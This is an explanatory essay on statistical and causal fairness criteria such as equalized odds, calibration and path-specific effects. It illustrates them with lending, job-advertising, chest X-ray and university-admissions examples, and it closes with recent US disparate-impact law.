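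The interest rate alone fails because it leaves the path through the credit rating open. In the noisy example, 76% of people in group a with high interest rates repay, compared with 48% in group b. Hair colour fails for the same reason. The three criteria therefore give different verdicts on a prediction that preserves all the information in a single feature:

| Feature used alone | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration by group |
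|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Credit rating | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Interest rate | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A model with several inputs usually combines them in a way that cannot be inverted. It can still be calibrated if it preserves the signal, which Baer and colleagues call θ. Here, θ is the chance of repayment given all the features. Race affects repayment only through θ in this graph, so θ satisfies calibration. In the noisy example, θ is 90% for people with good credit or a low rate and 20% for everyone else, and the lender's decision separates these two groups exactly. Because the interest rate is independent of race, a model that doesn't use race can also leave out the interest rate's contribution to θ and still be calibrated, as the credit rating alone is. But if the model loses part of the credit rating's contribution, it will generally fail.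 Lenders have to estimate θ from data, so in practice they can expect only approximate calibration.

Lenders that use race can satisfy calibration much more easily. In the noisy example, 83% of group a and 69% of group b repay. A lender could score everyone in group a at 0.83 and everyone in group b at 0.69. These scores are calibrated, even though the lender ignores everything about each applicant except race. Hardt and colleagues therefore regard calibration as a sign that a score makes full use of the protected attribute, rather than as protection against discrimination.

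### Why the two criteria conflict

If the groups repay at different rates, a lender can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration only in degenerate cases. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved this for scores, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version for yes-or-no predictions at about the same time. The result helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Researchers in educational testing had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

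The general argument assumes positivity, meaning that every combination of group, outcome and prediction has some chance of occurring. Suppose both criteria hold. Under equalized odds, once we know the outcome y, the prediction ŷ tells us nothing more about a person's group. Under calibration, once we know ŷ, y tells us nothing more. Therefore

P(A = a | Y = y) = P(A = a | Y = y, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(A = a | Ŷ = ŷ)

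for every pair of y and ŷ. If we hold ŷ fixed and change y, the right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too. Race is then independent of repayment, which contradicts the assumption that the groups repay at different rates.

A perfect prediction avoids the conflict because it violates positivity: nobody whom it expects to repay ever defaults. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for calibrated scores, this is the only exception. Let v be the average score among repayers and u the average among defaulters. Equalized odds makes v and u the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its repayment rate p, so

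p·v + (1 − p)·u = p, or (1 − p)·u = p·(1 − v)

If 80% of group a and 50% of group b repay, the equation gives u = 4(1 − v) for group a and u = 1 − v for group b. Both equations can hold only if u = 0 and v = 1, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately satisfying the criteria requires nearly equal repayment rates or nearly perfect prediction.

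Weakening calibration does not necessarily make it compatible with equalized odds. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) considers a weaker criterion, which requires only that the gap between the groups' average scores equal the gap between their repayment rates. Under equalized odds, the gap in scores is v − u times the gap in repayment rates, so v − u must be 1 and the prediction must again be perfect. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a different weakening, called Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds. A lender can also give one criterion priority. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes how to find yes-or-no rules that keep the predictive meaning of a decision equal across groups while coming as close as possible to equalized odds. These rules often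 perform nearly as well as the most accurate ones.

### Parity given the signal

Baer and colleagues argue against choosing equalized odds over calibration when the features cause the label. They call equalized odds "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion" in this case. Hardt and colleagues had recommended it partly because it always allows a perfect prediction, Ŷ = Y. Baer and colleagues reply that nobody can predict the noise in Y, so the best achievable prediction is θ, which equalized odds generally rules out.

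They therefore propose parity by signal:

Ŷ ⊥ A | θ

Under this criterion, people with the same chance of repaying should get the same distribution of predictions, whatever their race. The decision in the noisy example satisfies it, despite the unequal error rates. The group-mean adjustment from the previous section fails it, because it uses different cut-offs for people with the same chance of repaying. A model that uses hair colour also fails the criterion.

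Parity by signal has the same collider problem as equalized odds. Credit rating and interest rate both affect θ, so conditioning on θ connects the interest rate with race. In the noisy example, 56% of people in group a with a θ of 90% have a low interest rate, compared with 71% in group b. A lender that uses only the interest rate therefore fails parity by signal by the same margin as it failed equalized odds in the first example. If race affected repayment directly, θ would depend on race, and a lender could use race and still pass. The criterion is better for checking a finished model than for choosing features.

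Such a check needs θ, which nobody knows exactly. Baer and colleagues suggest replacing it with a prediction S that seems more accurate than the model under test. For example, if a simple model gives a feature the same weight in every group, an auditor could compare it with one that lets the weight vary by race. Baer and colleagues see a similar idea in Camelia Simoiu and colleagues' study of police searches for contraband, which tested whether officers required less evidence to search members of some racial groups than others.

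### The case for equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues knew that equalized odds requires a correction in graphs like this one. They analysed the graph race → income → repayment, in which income alone gives the best prediction. In their example, repayment counts as 1 and default as −1, and 88% of one group repay compared with 12% of the other. The groups' average outcomes differ by about 1.5 and their average incomes by about 3.5. Subtracting 1 from each income in the richer group and adding 1 to each income in the poorer group satisfies equalized odds without any randomness. It also reduces the gap in average scores to about 1.5, matching the gap in outcomes.

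They defend this shift as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the lender. A lender that maximises profit may not collect good data on a small group, and creditworthy members of that group then don't get loans because the lender cannot identify them. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for one group reduce the lender's profits on every group, so the lender has a reason to invest in better data.

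This argument is persuasive if better data would reduce the noise. If the lender could find out which applicants have insecure jobs, it could separate many of the future defaulters in the noisy example from the repayers, and the gap in false positive rates would shrink. But if people default because of accidents that happen after they get the loan, no data will help, and the lender would bear the cost of uncertainty it cannot reduce.

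Another defence starts from what people deserve. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) links equalized odds to rewarding merit and effort, because it compares people who are truly qualified. *Fair equality of chances* bases the choice of criterion on what justifies unequal treatment. If actual repayment justifies getting a loan, people who would repay should have the same chance of approval in every group, which leads to equalized odds. If the decision itself justifies differences in outcome, the same principle leads to calibration. A supporter of Baer and colleagues could answer that the chance of repayment should justify the loan, because only that chance exists when the lender decides.

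Equalized odds also accepts the outcome as given. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* points out that this criterion can miss unfairness when the protected attribute affects people's qualifications, as race affects the credit rating here.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a more limited role for error rates. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, also doubts that calibration is the right standard, because people do not ordinarily consider a hiring process unfairly biased just because it is uncalibrated. Hellman focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She does not think a difference between groups in this ratio is itself unfair, but considers it a reason to suspect biased data or a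 model that compounds an earlier injustice. Hardt and colleagues also say that equalized odds can help find problems that need investigation, but that violating it does not prove unfairness.

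## Job advertising: features that the outcome causes

A company has web users' browsing histories and wants to advertise a programming job to those who are likely to be programmers. Baer and colleagues adapted this case from the textbook by Barocas and his co-authors. The protected attribute is gender, and the label is whether the user is a programmer. The two features record visits to Pinterest and to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers.

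gender → programmer → visits Stack Exchange

gender → visits Pinterest

Here the label causes a feature, whereas repayment caused none of the loan features. The feature is visits to Stack Exchange, which people make when they have programming questions. The graph also assumes that programmers are equally likely to visit the site whatever their gender.

The path from gender to Stack Exchange runs through the label, which is a non-collider, so conditioning on the label blocks it. An arrow runs directly from gender to Pinterest, and no conditioning can block it. Under equalized odds, the company may therefore use Stack Exchange but not Pinterest. This fits most people's intuition, since visiting Stack Exchange is evidence that someone programs, while visiting Pinterest is evidence only of their gender.

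Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women are programmers, and 80% of programmers and 10% of other people visit Stack Exchange. Suppose also that 20% of men and 40% of women visit Pinterest, whatever their job. The company could show the advertisement to everyone who visits Stack Exchange, or to everyone who doesn't visit Pinterest.

| | Stack Exchange rule: men | Stack Exchange rule: women | Pinterest rule: men | Pinterest rule: women |
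|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who see the advertisement | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Other people who see it | 10% | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Everyone who sees it | 31% | 17% | 80% | 60% |
| Viewers who are programmers | 77% | 47% | 30% | 10% |

The Stack Exchange rule satisfies equalized odds exactly. The Pinterest rule misses 40% of women programmers and hardly helps the company. With equal numbers of men and women, 21% of viewers are programmers, compared with 20% of all users.

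A model trained for accuracy would still use Pinterest. Among Stack Exchange visitors, 69% of those who don't visit Pinterest are programmers, compared with 62% of those who do. Unlike the lender with hair colour, the company has no feature between gender and programming that would make Pinterest redundant, so it has to remove Pinterest, and it also has to leave out gender. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the same point: when groups differ only in how common the label is, as they do here, equalized odds follows from the graph only if the prediction doesn't use the group.

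### Reaching men and women equally

The Stack Exchange rule fails demographic parity because it reaches 31% of men and 17% of women. The share of programmers differs between men and women, so, as with the loans, no useful rule can satisfy both equalized odds and parity.

Baer and colleagues conclude that no useful prediction from these features satisfies demographic parity. But a company could make the influences of the two features cancel by also showing the advertisement to 72% of the Pinterest visitors who don't visit Stack Exchange. It would then reach 41% of each gender. Only about 2% of the additional women would be programmers, so this would do little to help the women who might want the job.

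Calibration by group fails too, because 77% of male visitors to Stack Exchange are programmers, compared with 47% of female visitors. To satisfy it, the company would have to use gender. It could give visitors scores of 77% for men and 47% for women, and non-visitors scores of 9% for men and 2% for women.

### When the label is a click

Advertisers rarely know who is a programmer, but they do know who clicks. Baer and colleagues consider the following graph more realistic:

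gender → programmer → visits Stack Exchange

programmer → clicks on the advertisement

gender → visits Pinterest

The label is now the click, and the company doesn't observe whether someone is a programmer. The click is a descendant of a node on the path from gender to Stack Exchange but is not on the path itself, so conditioning on it does not block the path. Stack Exchange therefore fails under equalized odds, like Pinterest.

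Suppose 50% of programmers and 5% of other people would click if they saw the advertisement. Of every 1,000 men, 150 programmers and 35 others would click. Of every 1,000 women, 50 programmers and 45 others would click. Programmers therefore make up a much larger share of the men who would click than of the women who would, so these men are also more likely to visit Stack Exchange. The Stack Exchange rule reaches 67% of the men who would click and 47% of the women. Among people who would not click, it reaches 23% of men and 14% of women.

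The size of the violation depends on how closely clicking corresponds to being a programmer. If 95% of programmers and 1% of others would click, the rule would reach 78% of the men who would click and 74% of the women who would. Changing these click rates doesn't change the rule, which still satisfies equalized odds with respect to being a programmer. A company could check this by asking a sample of users about their jobs.

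### Two graphs with the same data

The case for the Stack Exchange rule depends on the direction of the arrow between programming and browsing. Hardt and colleagues showed that data on the protected attribute, the label and the score cannot always settle such questions. They compared a graph like the job-advertising one with their lending graph, race → income → repayment. If programming courses take the place of income, both graphs can have the same label:

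gender → programmer → browsing

gender → courses → programmer

Let A be 1 for men and −1 for women. In Hardt and colleagues' construction, 88% of men and 12% of women are programmers, so the log-odds that someone is a programmer, knowing only their gender, are 2A. In the browsing graph, B is a measure of browsing that is normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is 1 for programmers and −1 for everyone else. Observing B adds 2B to the log-odds, so the total is 2(A + B). The best score is therefore S = A + B, and

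P(programmer | S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2S))

A man and a woman who both have a browsing measure of −0.5 get scores of 0.5 and −1.5, which correspond to chances of 73% and 5%. Most people would call this profiling by gender.

In the courses graph, let C measure the programming courses someone has taken. Suppose that within each gender C has the same distribution that S had, and that the chance of being a programmer depends on C by the same formula. The best score is then C, which doesn't use gender. The joint distribution of gender, label and score is the same as before, so the score again fails equalized odds and satisfies calibration by group, and an auditor with only these three columns cannot tell which score relies on profiling.

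The best score that satisfies equalized odds is also the same in the data under both graphs, but it means something different in each. In the browsing graph, it is B, which the company gets by ignoring gender. In the courses graph, it is C − A, so the company has to correct scores by gender, as Hardt and colleagues corrected incomes by race.

The normal distributions make the arithmetic neat, but the problem is more general. If a score is the exact chance of a positive label given gender and browsing, then gender adds no information once the score is known. One can therefore always imagine a feature that lies between gender and the label and has the same distribution as the score. (The example also corrects a remark by Baer and colleagues, who say that a prediction could satisfy calibration in the advertising graph only by encoding gender perfectly. The score A + B uses gender and is calibrated,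 but a score of 0 could belong to a man or a woman.)

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, turned this example into a theorem about causal graphs. They call courses a resolving variable if we accept that gender may influence the prediction through courses. If we do, the score is acceptable in the courses graph but not in the browsing graph, where gender influences it directly. They proved that no criterion based only on the joint distribution can in general distinguish the two graphs, even when that distribution includes the features. They conclude that people should argue about how the data arose before arguing about which criterion to apply.

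The two graphs imply different independences, so they can produce the same data only if faithfulness fails. In each graph, one variable is a sum or difference that exactly cancels an influence of gender. If an analyst has the features and can assume that nobody constructed them to cancel such an influence, the data may help to identify the graph. But Kilbertus and colleagues warn against making that assumption about predictions.

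### Reviews and X-rays

Most predictions are about the future, but some models identify something that already exists, such as a disease from a scan. Researchers call this anti-causal prediction because the model infers a cause from its effects.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that would stay the same if an irrelevant attribute of the input had been different. When the attribute is a protected one, this is counterfactual fairness. The paper proves that if the label causes the features, every such prediction satisfies equalized odds. This is because the prediction can use only the parts of the input that the attribute doesn't affect, and in the paper's graph those parts are connected to the attribute only through the label. If the features cause the label instead, and a common cause links the attribute to the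 label, the prediction satisfies demographic parity. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the correspondence to other graphs.

Equalized odds doesn't imply counterfactual fairness. The Stack Exchange rule satisfies equalized odds, but it isn't counterfactually fair if gender affects who becomes a programmer. A woman who doesn't program might have become a programmer, and visited Stack Exchange, if she had been a man. Veitch and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attribute and the label are correlated without either affecting the other.

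The researchers tested the theory on 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The label was whether the reviewer gave at least four stars, and the review's text is an effect of that opinion. For each review, the researchers used a virtual coin toss to decide how to spell a few common words, such as "the". They then selected reviews so that the coin matched the label only 30% of the time, which made the spelling useful for predicting the label but irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion.

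They trained versions of BERT, a language model, with a penalty for violating either equalized odds or demographic parity with respect to the spelling. Then they switched the spelling in each review. The predicted label changed in as few as 1.4% of reviews with the equalized-odds penalty and 2.8% with the demographic-parity penalty, but strong demographic-parity penalties greatly reduced accuracy. In another test, the model predicted whether a product was in the clothing category, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The demographic-parity penalty made the model more sensitive to this swap than it was without a penalty.

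Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, found a practical reason to want equalized odds when the label causes the features. Under equalized odds, a model's average error stays the same when the correlation between the protected attribute and the label changes, as long as the label is equally common overall. For example, the Stack Exchange rule misses 20% of programmers and wrongly includes 10% of other people, whatever their gender. If 20% of all users are programmers, its error rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%, however many of the programmers are women.

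They also proved a partial converse. Suppose one part of the input carries all the label's influence, and the model can recover that part. Among models whose error stays constant in this way, the most accurate one uses only that part. It satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity whenever the attribute and the label are correlated.

Their experiment used chest X-rays to detect pneumonia, with sex as the protected attribute. From a public collection of 224,316 images, they kept 21,232 studies of patients who either had pneumonia or had no abnormal findings. They removed many healthy women from the training data, so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. In the training data, 79% of the women therefore had pneumonia, compared with about 5% of the men. They tested each model on six sets of patients in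 which the share of women among pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95%.

An ordinary neural network was the most accurate on patients like those in the training data, but it relied on sex, and its accuracy fell quickly as the correlation weakened or reversed. A model with a demographic-parity penalty learned to use sex in the opposite direction. A direct penalty for violating equalized odds helped, but that model still relied somewhat on sex.

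The most stable model came closer to equalized odds than the one with the direct penalty. Makar and D'Amour trained it on data reweighted so that sex and pneumonia were no longer correlated, with a penalty for any remaining difference between the sexes. Each man with pneumonia counted 6.6 times and each woman with pneumonia 0.38 times. The direct penalty was less reliable because it compares men and women separately among the sick and the healthy, and each batch of 64 training images would include only about two men with pneumonia on average.

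This argument for equalized odds is strongest when the correlation is likely to change, as in the experiment, where the researchers had created it themselves. If a disease is more common in one sex wherever the model will be used, a model that takes sex into account will remain more accurate than one that satisfies equalized odds. The result about the most accurate stable model also requires that the disease look much the same in both groups. Makar and D'Amour think this is plausible for pneumonia and sex, but not for heart conditions and age, because heart conditions look very different on electrocardiograms of children and adults.

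## University admissions: mediators that may be used

Demographic parity and equalized odds treat every route from the protected attribute to the prediction the same way, but people often judge the routes separately. They may accept that sex influences an admissions decision through the applicant's choice of department, but object if it does so in any other way. The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

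For the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell looked for the source of the gap in a 1975 article in *Science*. Departments made the decisions, so they compared men and women department by department. Of the 85 departments they could examine, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. The six largest departments show how this fits with the overall gap:

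| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Together these six departments admitted 45% of men and 30% of women, although women had a higher admission rate than men in four of them. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had each applied to the departments in the same proportions as all applicants combined, 39% of men and 43% of women would have been admitted.

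The graph has two routes from sex to admission:

sex → department → admission

sex → admission

Reweighting the applications removes the route through department, and the remaining difference in admission rates slightly favours women. Bickel and his co-authors, and later Pearl, treated the route through department as fair, and the direct arrow from gender to admission as the one that would show discrimination by the departments.

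Others dispute the second judgement. Bickel and his co-authors thought that upbringing and schooling steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields. Chiappa and Isaac argue that the path could be unfair for this reason, or because a university had lowered admission rates in the departments that women preferred. The same graph and admission figures are consistent with a free choice of department, a choice made under social pressure, and a university that underfunds certain fields. The graph identifies the path, but judging whether it is fair also requires other facts and a view about who is responsible for them.

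### Admissible variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues formalise this judgement and call admissible variables "resolving". We accept that A may influence the prediction through these variables, such as programming courses in the advertising example. A feature or prediction shows unresolved discrimination if it is not itself admissible and some directed path reaches it from A without passing through an admissible variable. If department is admissible at Berkeley, only the direct arrow from sex to admission is a problem. If no variable is admissible, every directed path from A to the prediction is a problem, which gives a causal counterpart of demographic parity.

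A proxy is a descendant of A that we decide should not influence the prediction, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptic, who objects to every path from A unless it passes through an admissible variable, and someone with a more benevolent view, who accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. The two disagree about features labelled neither admissible nor proxies. If race affects which sports applicants play, and sport has neither label, the sceptic excludes sport and someone with the benevolent view may use it.

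Distinguishing a proxy from the attribute also makes experiments easier to imagine. Researchers can't assign race at random, but they can change the name on an application. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore define a predictor as free of proxy discrimination if its distribution of predictions stays the same whatever value an intervention gives the proxy.

Deleting the proxy from the inputs achieves this if the proxy affects none of the other features. Otherwise the model may need the proxy to undo its influence. Let P be 1 if an applicant has a name that referees associate with Black applicants and 0 otherwise, and let X be a referee's rating:

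X = α·A + β·P + noise

Ŷ = λ₁·P + λ₂·X

If we set P to a value p, the part of Ŷ that depends on p is (λ₁ + λ₂·β)·p. This part is zero when λ₁ = −λ₂·β, which gives Ŷ = λ₂·(X − β·P). If the name lowers an applicant's X by half a point (β = −0.5), the university adds half a point back. Race can still influence the prediction through α·A, which the benevolent view permits.

### A test score without family background

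Baer and colleagues apply the idea to a university that wants to predict which applicants would drop out:

race → test score → drops out

race → socioeconomic status → drops out

The admissions committee wants to use all the information in the test score, so the score is admissible. The committee wants to ignore socioeconomic status, even though status also affects dropping out. Neither of the earlier criteria allows full use of the score while excluding status. As with the credit rating, demographic parity would allow only the part of the score that is independent of race, and equalized odds excludes both features.

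What the committee wants is for race to have no effect on the prediction except through the test score. The controlled direct effect expresses this. Write T for the test score, and do(T = t) for setting it to t by intervention, which deletes the arrows into T. Then for any two races a and b and every score t,

P(Ŷ | do(A = a), do(T = t)) = P(Ŷ | do(A = b), do(T = t))

The committee cannot intervene on race or scores, but in this graph it doesn't have to. Let S be socioeconomic status, and consider a model that uses both T and S. Setting the score does not change anyone's status, and race is a root, so

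P(Ŷ | do(A = a), do(T = t)) = Σₛ P(Ŷ | t, s) × P(s | a)

Among real applicants of race a with score t,

P(Ŷ | A = a, T = t) = Σₛ P(Ŷ | t, s) × P(s | a, t)

Score and status are connected through race, which is held fixed here, and through dropping out, which is a collider. Within a racial group they are therefore independent, so P(s | a, t) = P(s | a) and the two sums are equal. The causal requirement becomes a condition on ordinary data:

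Ŷ ⊥ A | T

The committee can check whether each feature is d-separated from race given T. The test score passes because conditioning on it blocks the path race → test score → Ŷ. Socioeconomic status fails because the path race → socioeconomic status → Ŷ stays open. A feature that depends on race only through the test score, such as placement in a mathematics class by test result, also passes. When the graph is unknown, the same condition can guide statistical tests for choosing features.

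How much the criterion restricts a model depends on which features are labelled admissible. Baer and colleagues note that a deterministic model's output is always independent of race given all the model's features. A university that labels every feature admissible can therefore use any such model and still satisfy the criterion.

### A hidden common cause

Baer and colleagues warn that the simplification may fail if the admissible variable shares a cause with other variables. The d-separation rule shows why. Suppose conscientiousness affects both the test score and school attendance, and the university records only the last two:

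race → test score ← conscientiousness → attendance

The test score is now a collider, so conditioning on it connects race with attendance. Suppose half of each group is conscientious. In group a, 90% of conscientious applicants and 60% of the others get a high score. In group b, the figures are 60% and 20%. In both groups, 80% of conscientious applicants attend school regularly, compared with 40% of the others.

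In both groups, 60% attend regularly. But among high scorers, 75% of group b are conscientious, compared with 60% of group a, because those in group b had fewer other advantages. So 70% of high scorers in group b attend regularly, compared with 64% in group a. A model that rewards attendance therefore fails the criterion, even though race does not influence attendance.

Setting everyone's score by intervention would leave regular attendance at 60% in each group, so the controlled direct effect is zero and the failure is a false alarm. A model that rewarded attendance and subtracted a little for membership of group b could also wrongly pass, because the two influences cancel among applicants with equal scores. If the graph is right, the university can avoid both mistakes by holding the score fixed and averaging the model's output over attendance in each whole group, instead of only among people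 who got that score.

The statistician William Kruskal raised a version of this problem with Bickel about Berkeley admissions. If an applicant's state of residence affects both which department they choose and whether they are admitted, department is a collider between sex and residence. Departments could then discriminate by sex even if each one admitted men and women at equal rates.

### When a path labelled fair carries unfairness

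Training can also give an admissible feature an influence that it doesn't have in the world. Ashurst and colleagues describe a model trained to predict the scores that reviewers give CVs. Its only input is the applicant's degree, either mathematics or statistics. The reviewers give each degree 5 points, but they add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians.

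gender → degree → reviewer's score

gender → reviewer's score

A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average score for each degree. For mathematics this is 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6, and for statistics it is 5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 4.4. The model rates statistics lower only because more women study it. It ranks a male statistician whom the reviewers scored 6 below a female mathematician whom they scored 4.

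We can measure this by changing gender only along the path through degree and holding every other influence of gender fixed. The resulting change in the average prediction is a path-specific effect. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, men's average prediction is 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 5.36, and women's is 4.64, so the effect through degree is 0.72. In the reviewers' scores it is 0, because changing degree alone doesn't affect them. Ashurst and colleagues call the increase in the size of the effect from the scores to the predictions, here 0.72, a path-specific introduced effect.

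Simpler checks miss this problem. The prediction depends only on degree, so it satisfies Ŷ ⊥ A | degree exactly. The overall gap between men and women falls from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the predictions, which looks like an improvement. Anyone who considers degree a reasonable criterion would also label the path gender → degree → Ŷ fair.

The problem can arise even if the reviewers are fair. Suppose they reward coding experience, which matters for the job and which men have more of, but it isn't an input to the model. Degree then stands in for coding experience, and the model penalises statistics degrees as before. Ashurst and colleagues also warn that methods for suppressing an unfair path during training may shift its influence onto a path the designer has labelled fair.

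Kilbertus and colleagues let the user decide what counts as a proxy. An introduced effect offers some evidence, because a feature that carries much more of A's influence in the predictions than in the labels is probably a proxy for something else. Measuring an introduced effect is harder than checking a conditional independence, though, because it usually requires the causal graph and sometimes the exact equations.

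### Parity on some paths, accuracy on others

Most path-specific methods require the effect along unfair paths to be zero and place no limit on the fair ones. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, add a limit. They borrow the legal idea of business necessity, under which an organisation may use a criterion that disadvantages a group if its work requires it. For each path,

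- if business necessity does not cover the path, A's effect on the prediction along it must be zero;
- if business necessity covers the path, A's effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome.

If business necessity covers degree, the CV model fails this test, because the effect through degree is 0.72 in its predictions and 0 in the scores it imitates. A model that predicted 5 for everyone would pass, because the effect through degree would also be 0 in its predictions.

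In their standard graph, Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish a direct effect of A, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious association through variables such as age that are correlated with A but not caused by it. Together, these three parts make up the overall gap between groups. If business necessity covers none of them, all three must be zero, as demographic parity would suggest. If it covers all three, the gap in predictions must match the gap in outcomes, which they connect with calibration by group. A model that predicts the exact chance of the outcome from all the variables matches the gaps and is calibrated by group, but a model can match the gaps without being calibrated. Matching the gaps is closer to the weaker criterion that Stewart and colleagues studied for loans, which compares only average scores and average outcomes.

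Plečko and Bareinboim tried the procedure on COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, imagining a court that accepted differences due to age and sex but no other influence of race. The direct effect of race was about 6 percentage points on the score but close to zero on reoffending. The effect through offence history was 7.7 points on the score and 5.1 on reoffending. Both effects on the score should have been zero, so the score failed the test. The part associated with age and sex passed because its 3.8 points in the score were statistically indistinguishable from the 3.2 in reoffending. As Plečko and Bareinboim extended business necessity to more paths, retrained predictions moved from demographic parity towards calibration.

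This approach replaces a choice between two incompatible criteria with a decision about each path, which seems easier to argue about. But for paths covered by business necessity, it uses the recorded outcome as the standard. If the reviewers had undervalued statistics because many women study it, a model that matched their decisions would meet that standard while repeating their bias.

### Business necessity in American law

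American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group without adequate justification. Business necessity is part of disparate impact doctrine. Federal agencies have abandoned much of that doctrine since President Trump issued an executive order against it in 2025.

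For universities, the main statute is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the Department of Education (2026) did the same, effective July 24, 2026. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) write that the department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination, though they expect a legal challenge. Private plaintiffs cannot easily bring disparate-impact claims instead, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they could not sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations.

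Title VII of the same act covers employers. In June 2026, the Department of Justice announced a legal opinion against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines, in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. Under the opinion, an employer may use practices generally related to job performance, and SAT scores are one of its examples. The employer has to show only that the practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A challenger has to prove that the practice caused the unequal outcome and name an equally effective alternative that would make the outcome less unequal. Under this standard, employers may use almost any mediator that predicts job performance.

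The opinion does not change Title VII itself or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). In lending, a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). As of May 2026, mortgage lenders still faced disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (LexBlog, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

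Federal regulators are therefore much less likely than before to ask a university to justify a test that lowers one group's admission rate. The university also has little freedom to use race to correct for the test's effects, because the Supreme Court largely ended race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023).

### What causal constraints cost

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues examined how imposing causal definitions of fairness affects university admissions. In their graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both college preparation and the test score. Preparation also affects the score and the chance of graduating. The university sees only race and the test score, and can admit a fixed share of applicants.

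The analysis covers decision-makers who value both the number of admitted students who graduate and the number who belong to a target group with fewer opportunities. They may give any weight, including zero, to the second. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of them would prefer the same alternative policy, and that alternative fills no more places.

They simulated 100,000 applicants and found the best admissions policy under each of several fairness definitions, including counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and a causal version of equalized odds. The last requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. For every definition, another policy produced more graduates and admitted more students from the target group.

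Counterfactual fairness required the university to admit everyone with the same probability. For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, that chance must equal the average chance they would have had in the other group, taken over all the scores they might have got there. The average can equal the highest chance only if every one of those scores gives that chance. If they could have got any score, everyone in the other group must therefore have the highest chance. The same argument, applied to the other group, shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

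Path-specific fairness led to the same lottery, even though Nilforoshan and colleagues treated the influence of race through college preparation as legitimate. They constrained only the part of the score that directly reflected opportunities, such as access to coaching. The committee sees a single score that combines the two influences.

A lottery can be wasteful. For example, a university might have 250 places and 500 applicants from each of two groups, a and b. In group a, half of the applicants have a 90% chance of graduating and half have a 50% chance. In group b, the target group, the chances are 80% and 40%. A lottery admits about 125 people from each group, of whom about 163 graduate in total. If the university instead chose 120 of the stronger applicants from group a and 130 from group b, 212 would graduate, and group b would get more places than under the lottery.

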